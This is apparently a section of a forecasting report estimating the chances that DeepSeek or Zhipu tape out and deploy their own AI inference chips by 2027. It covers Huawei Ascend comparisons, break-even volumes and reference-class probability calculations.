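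The developer must then make many chips work together. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash runs efficiently only on 128 accelerators or more, 64 for reading prompts and 64 for generating answers, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. A few dozen sample chips could run the model, but not efficiently enough to show whether the chip was competitive. The developer needs switches, cables and software to connect the chips. Huawei's largest system for the Ascend 950 links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in a cluster of 8,192 chips. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but distant ones share theirs, so the software has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

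Faults also become routine at this scale. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a group of 64 has a failure about every four weeks, and an installation of 10,000 has one every four or five hours. The serving software has to detect each fault and move users to other chips. Faults that produce wrong numbers without stopping the chip are harder to find.

Four projects give an idea of how long all this takes.

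| Chip | Working samples | Regular use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | January 2026, sent to customers | Full shipments from the second half of 2026 | About 6 months |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | June 2026 | End of 2026, if on schedule | About 6 months |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | April 2023 | Early 2024 | 9–11 months |
| Tencent Zixiao | November 2021 | 2023 | At least 13 months |

The Huawei dates come from *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware). Huawei had sold several generations of Ascend chips by then and had been developing their software, CANN, since 2018. Six months is therefore close to the best case, and a first-time developer should expect six to twelve months.

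### How much time TileLang and DeepInfer save

DeepSeek could probably be faster than most newcomers because it has already moved its software from one kind of chip to another. On 30 September 2026 it released versions of its main tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. These versions match its earlier Nvidia tools one for one, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

TileLang is a programming language for writing fast routines. The programmer divides a calculation into tiles, blocks of data small enough to fit in a chip's fastest memory, and the compiler determines how a particular chip should process them. Once a chipmaker writes one adapter, known as a backend, existing TileLang programs can run on its hardware. DeepSeek would write a backend for its own chip instead of rewriting every routine.

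DeepInfer serves the models, which involves grouping requests, managing memory and scheduling the work. DeepSeek published it in October and added its production code for Ascend on 1 December. ServerNews reports that the public version lacks cache management and load balancing, but DeepSeek has both in-house.

The Ascend work also shows how much a chip's speed can improve after it first runs a model. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek raised each 950DT's generation speed from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800 by rewriting routines and spreading the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32. A rival chip designed to double the original speed would now be slower than the 950DT.

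These tools might save DeepSeek two to four months between samples and regular use. They would save less than the Ascend work suggests, because Huawei supplied a mature compiler and gave DeepSeek what it called "unconditional and strong support", according to DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yapay zekâ çiplerinin tasarımına katkıda bulunuyor*. DeepSeek would have to do that work itself for its own chip. The published speeds of its communication library also came from an experimental setup that engineers had tuned by hand, as Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) points out. The tools would not shorten lifetime tests or the wait for servers.

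### The chips a newcomer has to beat

Huawei's 950PR, for reading prompts, and 950DT, for generating answers, use the same processor but different memory. Infobae's *Huawei adelanta tres trimestres el lanzamiento de su chip Ascend 960DT* (2026) quotes Huawei's announcement that their successor, the 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The matching 960PR should follow in the third quarter.

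| Chip | 4-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 quadrillion | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Over 80,000 yuan ($12,000) |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 quadrillion | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | About 250,000 yuan ($37,300) |
| Ascend 960DT | About 4 quadrillion | Up to about 244 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Unknown |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 quadrillion | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | About $40,000 |

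The 960DT's speed and memory are estimated by dividing Huawei's totals for a 4,096-chip system by the number of chips. The speed estimate also assumes that 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit, as it is on the 950. The 960DT's bandwidth figure comes from TecnoAndroid.

Huawei is raising the price of its 950DT chip. In September it raised the indicated price by 20 to 50 percent over quotes from two months earlier, according to Reuters' sources in Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, cites a Bloomberg source who put the increase at about 60 percent in three months. The article adds that the 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300. At $37,300, it offers a little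 over half as much per dollar.

Supply is a bigger problem than price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make only 320,000 950DTs in 2026, a quarter of them with smuggled memory. Demand rose so much after the November US export rules that some recent orders won't arrive until the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*.

Because of that queue, a launch in early 2027 does not guarantee that anyone outside Huawei will have thousands of 960DTs by July. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* also mentions production bottlenecks. The rival chip on 7 July 2027 will therefore probably still be the 950DT. There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that it will be the 960DT by 6 December 2027.

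The 960DT may also be expensive. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make it on the same SMIC process as the 950, so most of the extra speed has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which costs more and adds more that can go wrong. Huawei's plans for the series are still changing. Infobae cites the analyst Rui Ma, who noticed that Huawei had promised a 15,488-chip system in 2025 but now describes one with 4,096.

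Other Chinese suppliers could raise the standard further. Biren told Global Times that customers were testing its next chip and that the chip performed about as well as Nvidia's H200. Biren has an interest in making that claim, and it has not announced a price or quantity.

Nvidia's newest chips would be much harder to beat. The B300 is rated for 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's 950DT, and Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Chinese developers cannot normally buy Nvidia's newest chips, so a DeepSeek chip can count as competitive while remaining far behind them. The H200, which the United States may license for sale in China, would have less effect on the standard a DeepSeek chip has to meet. UDN reports that Chinese journalists who compared published tests found the 950DT slightly faster than the H200 at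 inference. DeepInfer also doesn't support the H200's generation, so DeepSeek would have to adapt its software before using many H200s.

### DeepSeek's results on Ascend

The best evidence of what the 950DT can do comes from DeepSeek's own service. On 1 December 2026, the company published figures for V4.1-Flash on the 950DT and on an unnamed rival chip. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports that the industry generally believes the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

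| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for each request | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

DeepSeek applied the same prices to both cards, so revenue measures how much work each did. The 950DT did 37 percent as much as the GB200. That is more than its peak 8-bit speed would suggest, which TecnoAndroid puts at only 17 percent of the GB200's, but less than its memory bandwidth would suggest, which is half the GB200's. A newcomer with limited access to good factories should therefore put more effort into memory than into arithmetic speed.

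The figures probably understate the gap, because the rival was also responding to each user faster, and a chip can usually serve more users if it responds to each one more slowly. TecnoAndroid reports that, at the same speed per user, a 950DT generates about 30 percent as many tokens as a GB200.

The revenue figures come from a busy afternoon, so they don't show what a card earns over a whole day. They also depend on an unusual amount of repetition in the prompts. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of the input, which left only about 2,700 new tokens in an average prompt of 98,000. A service with less repetition would earn less per card, and the gap between the chips might be different.

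DeepSeek did not publish what it paid for the chips, how much power they use or what they cost to run, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao notes. If an Ascend 950DT and a B200 cost the same, the Ascend's purchase cost per token is about 2.7 times the B200's. But a Chinese company may pay much more than the usual price for a B200, if it can get one at all.

### What Zhipu's claim leaves out

Global Times reported Zhipu's August claim to match mainstream Nvidia GPUs on cost per token. The claim sounds much more favourable to Chinese chips than DeepSeek's results, but the two may not conflict, because "mainstream" could mean the H20 or H100 instead of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. The 950DT's results are close to those of the H200, so a well-run Chinese system could match Nvidia's older chips and still be far behind its newer ones.

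Zhipu's statement is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's figures. Zhipu gave no cost in yuan, no response times and no breakdown by supplier, and did not explain how it counted electricity or chip prices. Its low prices for GLM-5.3-Flash don't prove low costs either, since AI companies often sell new models cheaply to win customers. The statement does show that Zhipu can serve a popular model on Chinese chips it already has, so it has less urgent need to spend several hundred million dollars on its own chip.

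### DeepSeek's work with Huawei

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Inference went better. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch of V4 in April 2026, and that DeepSeek gave early access to the model to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. According to UDN's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力*, the two companies also worked together to specify the system that links many Ascend chips, to answer long prompts quickly and cheaply. DeepSeek says it expects to cut the price of its V4-Pro model sharply once these systems ship in quantity.

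By October, the work had moved on to future chips. Huawei's engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and build its suggestions on calculation and data transfer into their designs, according to Exame's summary of the report in The Information. DeepSeek would want this kind of influence from a chip of its own. But Huawei also has to satisfy its other customers, so it may reject a feature that only DeepSeek's models would use.

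DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which makes it an unusually important customer for Huawei. At 250,000 yuan each, the cards would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, although a buyer of that size would presumably get a discount. That is more than the 31 to 36 billion yuan from its June fundraising that DeepSeek planned to spend on infrastructure, but it was also seeking several billion dollars more, according to 黃捷's *彭博︰DeepSeek擬部署逾16萬顆華為AI晶片 為新數據中心提供算力*. Even with enough money, DeepSeek could wait more than a year for Huawei to fill the order, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*.

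The companies are now trying again to train models on Chinese chips. A source told Bloomberg in September that DeepSeek had no plans to train models on the 950DT, but The Information reported in October that DeepSeek hoped to start by the end of the year. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use the chips as the main training hardware for its next big model. According to The Standard, Liang Wenfeng has told investors that training on Chinese chips is one of DeepSeek's biggest strategic bets and that he expects Huawei to catch up with Nvidia within a few years.

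### What the partnership means for DeepSeek's own chip

The partnership makes it less urgent for DeepSeek to build its own chip. DeepSeek gets many of the features it wants without paying for the design, and Huawei takes the risk that the chip fails. Both projects also need engineers who can write fast routines for a new chip. Such engineers are rare, and DeepSeek needs them in 2027 to get training working on Ascend. If Liang really expects Huawei to catch up with Nvidia, he must also expect that a first DeepSeek chip arriving in 2028 would have to compete with a Huawei chip much better than the 950DT.

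But the work with Huawei also teaches DeepSeek's engineers how a chip design team makes decisions and which of the features they request take up a lot of chip area. The software they wrote for Ascend would be useful on a third kind of chip. And as DeepSeek's orders grow, it depends more on one company, which can raise prices by half in a summer or put other customers first. DeepSeek still supports both Nvidia and Huawei in DeepInfer, which suggests it doesn't want to rely on either.

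A custom chip would protect DeepSeek from only part of this risk. Huawei raised its prices mainly because memory became more expensive, and DeepSeek would have to buy memory in the same market and wafers from the same foundry. But DeepSeek would no longer pay Huawei's profit margin or depend on Huawei's decisions about who gets chips first. Even an unfinished design might help DeepSeek negotiate prices, since Huawei would know it had an alternative coming.

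The partnership probably lowers DeepSeek's chance of having its own chip in 2027 but barely changes its chance of having one by 2030. A company with a supplier willing to redesign chips for it doesn't need to rush its own, but it still has good reason to keep a small team working on one.

### How many chips repay the cost

A custom chip saves money only if the total saving across all chips exceeds the one-off development cost. A $400 million development cost comes to $40,000 per chip if the firm makes 10,000 chips and $4,000 if it makes 100,000.

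Each chip would cost roughly $25,000 to make. Its four stacks of high-bandwidth memory would cost about $18,000 to $21,000 at grey-market prices, including an allowance for packages that fail. The processor would add less than $1,000, even at a poor yield. Packaging, testing, the circuit board and a design partner's fee might add about $4,000.

If one custom chip does the same work as one Ascend 950DT, it saves the difference between their costs:

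$37,300 − $25,000 = $12,300 per chip

$400 million ÷ $12,300 ≈ 33,000 chips

DeepSeek would therefore have to replace about a fifth of its planned 160,000 Ascends to break even. Zhipu, which has 100,000 chips in service, would have to replace a third of them and would first need to find the $400 million.

The result depends heavily on performance. If the custom chip does only 80 percent of a 950DT's work, it replaces $29,800 worth of Ascend chips and saves $4,800, so the break-even point rises to 83,000 chips. Below 67 percent, each chip loses money. A batch of 10,000 would break even only if each chip did about 1.74 times the work of a 950DT, which would be hard for a first design made on the same factory's process. These figures leave out servers and electricity, which would add to a slow chip's disadvantage because it needs more of both to do the same work.

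Because the competitive standard excludes development cost, a chip could meet it and still lose money overall. DeepSeek might accept a loss on a first chip if it expected to spread the development cost over later versions.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the custom chip arrives a year late and has to compete with the 960DT. If the 960DT does twice the work of a 950DT for one and a half times the price, work that cost $37,300 on the 950DT would cost about $28,000 on the 960DT. The table compares the break-even volumes.

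| Work done by the custom chip, compared with a 950DT | Break-even against the 950DT | Break-even against the 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83,000 chips | Never |
| 100% | 33,000 chips | 134,000 chips |
| 120% | 20,000 chips | 47,000 chips |
| 150% | 13,000 chips | 24,000 chips |

The comparison depends heavily on the 960DT's price, which is an assumption. If the 960DT cost twice as much as the 950DT, the delay would not change these figures. If it cost the same, a custom chip would have to do more than 1.3 times the work of a 950DT to save any money. Cheaper memory would help the custom chip but would probably lower Huawei's prices too.

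Huawei plans a new generation every year, with the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. A chip that is 20 percent better than its rival at launch may therefore lead for only a year, and a respin could take up half of that year.

DeepSeek can't get as many Ascends as it wants, although these calculations assume it can. If the alternative to a custom chip is no chip, the custom chip should be valued by what it earns rather than by what it saves over buying an Ascend. At half the revenue DeepSeek reported for its busy afternoon, a card as good as the 950DT would bring in 59 yuan an hour, or about $77,000 a year. Ten thousand of them would bring in about $770 million a year before electricity and other running costs, nearly twice the development cost. In a shortage, DeepSeek would lose that income if the chips arrived a year late.

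This is the strongest economic argument for a custom chip, but it holds only if the chip adds to China's total supply. DeepSeek gains little if its chips use memory and wafers that would otherwise go into its Ascend order. A prompt-reading chip with LPDDR memory would avoid most of that conflict, but it would have to compete with the much cheaper 950PR.

The shortage also makes it harder to infer quality from use. Companies normally abandon a disappointing first chip, as Meta did, so a developer that installs 10,000 has probably found them worth running. But in a shortage, DeepSeek might install chips that cost more per token than Ascends because it could get them. OpenAI's Jalapeño, made in a better factory with a more experienced partner, only about matched Nvidia's newest system on tokens per dollar. If DeepSeek has 10,000 of its own chips in service by 6 December 2027, there is about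 a 40 percent chance that they match the best available rival on cost per token. The chance that they match it and someone publishes enough data to prove it by the following June is lower, about 30 percent.

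## Calculating the probability

A forecaster can estimate when a project will finish by adding up the time its remaining steps will take (the inside view) or by looking at how long similar projects took (the outside view). The two views give different dates for DeepSeek's chip, and each has a known weakness.

### Why plans built from steps run late

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe a "planning fallacy": people underestimate how long their work will take even when they remember missing earlier deadlines. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Any one delay may be unlikely, but a project with many steps has many chances of a delay. If a chip project has five stages, each with an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is:

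0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 percent

Planners who know this usually add a safety margin, but it tends to be too small. Experience doesn't solve the problem either. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) describe people who think such predictions are usually unrealistic but are still optimistic about their next task.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that rail projects cost on average 45 percent more than forecast, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and, where projects compete for money, deliberate exaggeration. If poor data were the cause, some forecasts would be too high and others too low, and they would improve with time. Optimism and exaggeration could also affect news about AI chips, since a promising project helps a company raise money and bargain with suppliers.

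Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to remember how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. This team took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his first estimate but had not used that knowledge.

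A Monte Carlo simulation of the schedule, which draws a random duration for each step thousands of times, would produce a range of dates but would not solve the problem. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that such simulations are still an inside view and tend to underestimate. If the planner's durations are too short, the simulated ones will be too short as well.

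### Combining the two views

Kahneman and Tversky propose starting from the average for similar projects and moving part of the way towards one's own estimate:

forecast = class average + predictability × (own estimate − class average)

Predictability runs from 0, when the forecaster's information is useless, to 1, when it is perfect. A rough estimate is twice the share of pairs of cases the forecaster could rank correctly, minus 1. For example, suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

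A well-informed outsider using public information might pick the faster of two AI chip projects about three times in four. That gives a predictability of 0.5, which puts the forecast halfway between the two views. Kahneman and Tversky meant the formula for quantities such as sales, so using it for probabilities is a rough adaptation. They also warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

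### The schedule for a new project

The table gives durations in months for a chip made on SMIC's 7 nm process. The fast design time is OpenAI's, the middle one is the midpoint of the range estimated for DeepSeek, and the slow one is the top of the usual range given by Tom's Hardware. The dates count from 7 July 2026, the assumed start of the search for a partner.

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
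|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a partner | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Design | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| **Tape-out** | **July 2027** | **February 2028** | **January 2029** |
| Masks and wafers | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Packaging | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Testing until a model runs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Working samples** | **December 2027** | **September 2028** | **November 2029** |
| Build-up to 10,000 chips | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| **Volume delivery** | **June 2028** | **June 2029** | **November 2030** |

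Some of this work can overlap. A developer can write the specification while it negotiates with partners, which might save two or three months. It can also write software, order substrates and look for memory during the design stage. But the factory can't start until the design is finished, packaging has to wait for the wafers, and testing has to wait for the packages. Production can begin before testing ends only if the developer risks money on an unproven chip.

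Even at OpenAI's pace, a company starting from scratch would miss a one-year deadline. Nine months of design, three to four in the factory and one in packaging add up to 13 to 14 months, not counting time to find a partner or test the chips. OpenAI's own first chips came back about 15 months after design began, according to Shan and colleagues' dates.

If finding a partner takes three months and testing takes one, working samples would be ready on the fast schedule in the second half of December 2027, just after the second deadline. They could be ready in October if the partner talks overlapped with work on the specification. A company that began its search in July 2026 could therefore meet the second deadline for samples, but only if almost every stage went as fast as it ever has.

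### If DeepSeek had already started designing

DeepSeek may have been well ahead of that schedule in July 2026. One of Reuters' sources said the project had begun about a year earlier. If the first engineers spent six months on the specification and started detailed design in January 2026, a design phase of 12 to 18 months would lead to tape-out between January and July 2027. Working samples would follow between June and December, so DeepSeek might meet even the first deadline.

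The Straits Times' version of the Reuters story describes talks with chip-design firms, and a company halfway through a design doesn't normally need such talks. The scenario in which a secret design has been under way since January 2026 therefore gets a weight of only 10 percent.

A more likely scenario, at 40 percent, is that the talks succeeded and detailed design began around October 2026. The remaining 50 percent covers the cases where DeepSeek still has no partner, has started only preliminary work, or has dropped the idea. DeepSeek has reasons to wait. According to a Chinese press report relayed by UDN, Huawei plans to give it most of the early output of the Ascend 960DT. Huxiu's commentator also doubts that DeepSeek could recover a development cost of more than $400 million through its own servers, because, unlike Alibaba, it has no cloud business to share the expense.

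The weights and all the probabilities below are this reference's estimates, except where another forecaster is named. The table shows the chance that DeepSeek tapes out by each date. It includes early January and early June 2027 because those are the latest tape-out dates that would leave time for working samples by the two deadlines.

| Start of detailed design | Weight | Early January 2027 | Early June 2027 | 7 July 2027 | 6 December 2027 |
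|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, in secret | 10% | 20% | 50% | 55% | 80% |
| October 2026, with a partner | 40% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 25% |
| Later or never | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 2% | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| With an 85% chance of a factory slot | | 2% | 5% | 6% | 16% |
| Outside view | | 5% | 14% | 14% | 29% |
| **Combined forecast** | | **3%** | **10%** | **10%** | **22%** |

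The outside view counts the eight earlier projects and four assumed failures that journalists never heard about. It applies Laplace's rule, then cuts the result by a third because none of the eight is known to have used a foundry in mainland China. Five of the eight had taped out within 17 months, the time from July 2026 to the second deadline:

(5 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2) × 2/3 ≈ 29 percent

The outside view is more optimistic than the inside view here, which is unusual. It may be too high because each of the eight companies had a team or a design when its timeline began, while DeepSeek may not have started, a possibility the inside view already allows for. The reduction for the foundry may also be too small. But DeepSeek could know things about its progress that would make the outside view look too low. Without that information, the midpoint between the two views is a reasonable compromise.

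### The four outcomes

The forecast also has to allow for secrecy, since a tape-out without public evidence doesn't count. There is about an 80 percent chance that a real DeepSeek tape-out would become public in time. For the second deadline, that gives:

22% × 80% ≈ 18 percent

Working samples require a tape-out by early June 2027, a few hundred stacks of memory with packaging to match (90 percent), and chips that can run a model within a few months (75 percent). With the same allowance for evidence:

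10% × 90% × 75% × 80% ≈ 5 percent

Volume delivery by the same date would require DeepSeek to tape out by early June, order thousands of chips without waiting for test results (25 percent), get the wafers (45 percent) and find the memory, substrates and packaging (50 percent, between the estimates for fast and ordinary memory). The first version of the chip would also have to be good enough to serve users, with software and servers ready in time (25 percent):

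10% × 25% × 45% × 50% × 25% ≈ 0.14 percent

That figure is too precise to take literally. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people name a range they are 98 percent sure contains the true value, they are typically wrong more than a quarter of the time, so forecasters should be wary of near-certainty. A more sensible estimate is 0.5 percent, which allows for mistakes in the model and for barriers that might be overcome together. If DeepSeek did deliver that many chips, there would be about a 30 percent chance of proving them competitive.

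Zhipu would start much later. If it assembles a team and chooses a partner by January 2027, its chance of taping out on the outside view is 5 percent by July and 14 percent by December. On the inside view the chance is almost zero, because the company would have to match OpenAI's pace while on the Entity List. Halfway between the two views, the chances are about 2 percent by July and 8 percent by December. Zhipu was only considering a chip when The Information reported on it, so there is perhaps an even chance that it goes ahead at all. Including that and the allowance for evidence, the final estimates are 1 percent by July and 3 percent by December.

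| Outcome | DeepSeek, 7 July 2027 | DeepSeek, 6 December 2027 | Zhipu, 7 July 2027 | Zhipu, 6 December 2027 | At least one, 7 July 2027 | At least one, 6 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | 8% | 18% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 21% |
| Working samples | 2% | 5% | <0.1% | <1% | 2% | 6% |
| Volume delivery | <0.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% |
| Competitive volume delivery | <0.1% | 0.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.2% |

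The last two columns include a 1 percent chance that another newcomer, such as Moonshot, tapes out by the first deadline, and a 3 percent chance by the second.

### Why simple multiplication misleads

Multiplying the chances of getting wafers and memory is correct only if the two are independent. That is unlikely in China, where the government can influence both.

Suppose DeepSeek has a 45 percent chance of getting enough wafers and a 35 percent chance of getting enough high-bandwidth memory. If the two were independent, it would get both 16 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the state backs the project, and that backing raises each chance to 90 percent. To keep the overall chances at 45 and 35 percent, the chances without backing must be about 26 and 11 percent. The chance of getting both is then:

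30% × 90% × 90% + 70% × 26% × 11% ≈ 26 percent

DeepSeek's average chance of clearing each barrier is no higher, but its chance of clearing both is more than one and a half times as high. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of clearing many obstacles as if they were independent can therefore get a figure that is much too low.

A new export rule could make several steps harder at once. The November 2026 rule cut off access to foreign foundries. According to UDN, it also sent more buyers to Huawei, whose extra orders compete for the Chinese wafers and memory that a newcomer would need. If the trade truce ended, the software restrictions and the Affiliates Rule could return together.

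Shared causes have the opposite effect on the chance that at least one company succeeds. If the developers' chances of taping out by 6 December 2027 were independent, that chance would be:

1 − (0.82 × 0.97 × 0.97) ≈ 23 percent

The table's estimate is 21 percent for two reasons. The same shortage or export rule could stop all the developers, and a sudden increase in state support would probably help DeepSeek most, which already accounts for most of the total.

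### What would change the estimates

The next table changes one assumption at a time for DeepSeek.

| Assumption | Tape-out by 7 July 2027 | Tape-out by 6 December 2027 | Working samples by 6 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 8% | 18% | 5% |
| AI halves the remaining design time | 18% | 31% | 10% |
| SMIC gives DeepSeek priority | 9% | 19% | 6% |
| A foreign foundry is available | 12% | 27% | 8% |
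| Detailed design began in January 2026 | 30% | 41% | 19% |

If AI halved design time, a project that chose its partner in October 2026 could tape out between April and July 2027. The chance of working samples would rise by fewer percentage points than the chance of tape-out, because a design finished in July would still be in packaging or testing at the second deadline. The main forecast already includes some help from AI, because OpenAI had such help during its nine months. That help came from 2025 models, and 2027 models may help more. The outside view in this test still relies on projects that mostly had no help from AI, so 31 percent may be too low.

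Priority at SMIC makes little difference to the first two outcomes, because a trial run needs few wafers. But it could roughly double the chance of volume production, to about 1 percent.

A foreign foundry would give DeepSeek a more reliable process and a better choice of proven circuit blocks. Under the test's assumptions, this raises an October project's chance of taping out by 6 December 2027 from 25 to 40 percent and removes the one-third cut from the outside view. But the scenario is very unlikely, and DeepSeek would have to redo any layout it had already made for SMIC.

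The start date matters most. Reliable evidence that DeepSeek was already designing circuits in January 2026 would more than double the chance of a tape-out by the second deadline and nearly quadruple the chance of working samples. News that it had chosen a partner only in December 2026 would sharply lower both. A report with the design partner's name and the date work began would therefore help a forecaster more than any announcement about SMIC's capacity.

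### Other forecasts

There appears to be no prediction market on whether DeepSeek or Zhipu will make its own chip. The closest question is about an American newcomer. In *Will George Hotz's proposed AI chip company release a consumer product* (2021), on the prediction site Metaculus, 49 forecasters put the chance of a product by 2030 at 20 percent. The company had more than eight years, but it was only a proposal and needed to sell a product to the public. DeepSeek has far more money and needs a chip only for its own use, so the comparison mainly confirms that forecasters are cautious about first-time chipmakers.

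Metaculus has also run a tournament, *Chinese AI Chips*, since December 2023 to inform American policy. Its forecasters gave a 99.9 percent chance that a Chinese firm would place a large order for domestic AI chips before 2027. They gave an 80 percent chance that, if any Chinese firm trained a frontier model by then, at least one such model would be trained mainly on Chinese chips. Those questions are about the use of Chinese chips in general, so Huawei could satisfy both without DeepSeek or Zhipu designing a chip.

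Press estimates, such as HotHardware's two to three years from concept to tape-out, are more pessimistic than the main forecast. The 18 percent chance of a DeepSeek tape-out is higher than those estimates suggest because the company may have started before July and because OpenAI has shown that a first chip can be developed much faster than usual. If DeepSeek only began in July and OpenAI's speed depended on Broadcom and TSMC, the probability should be below 10 percent.
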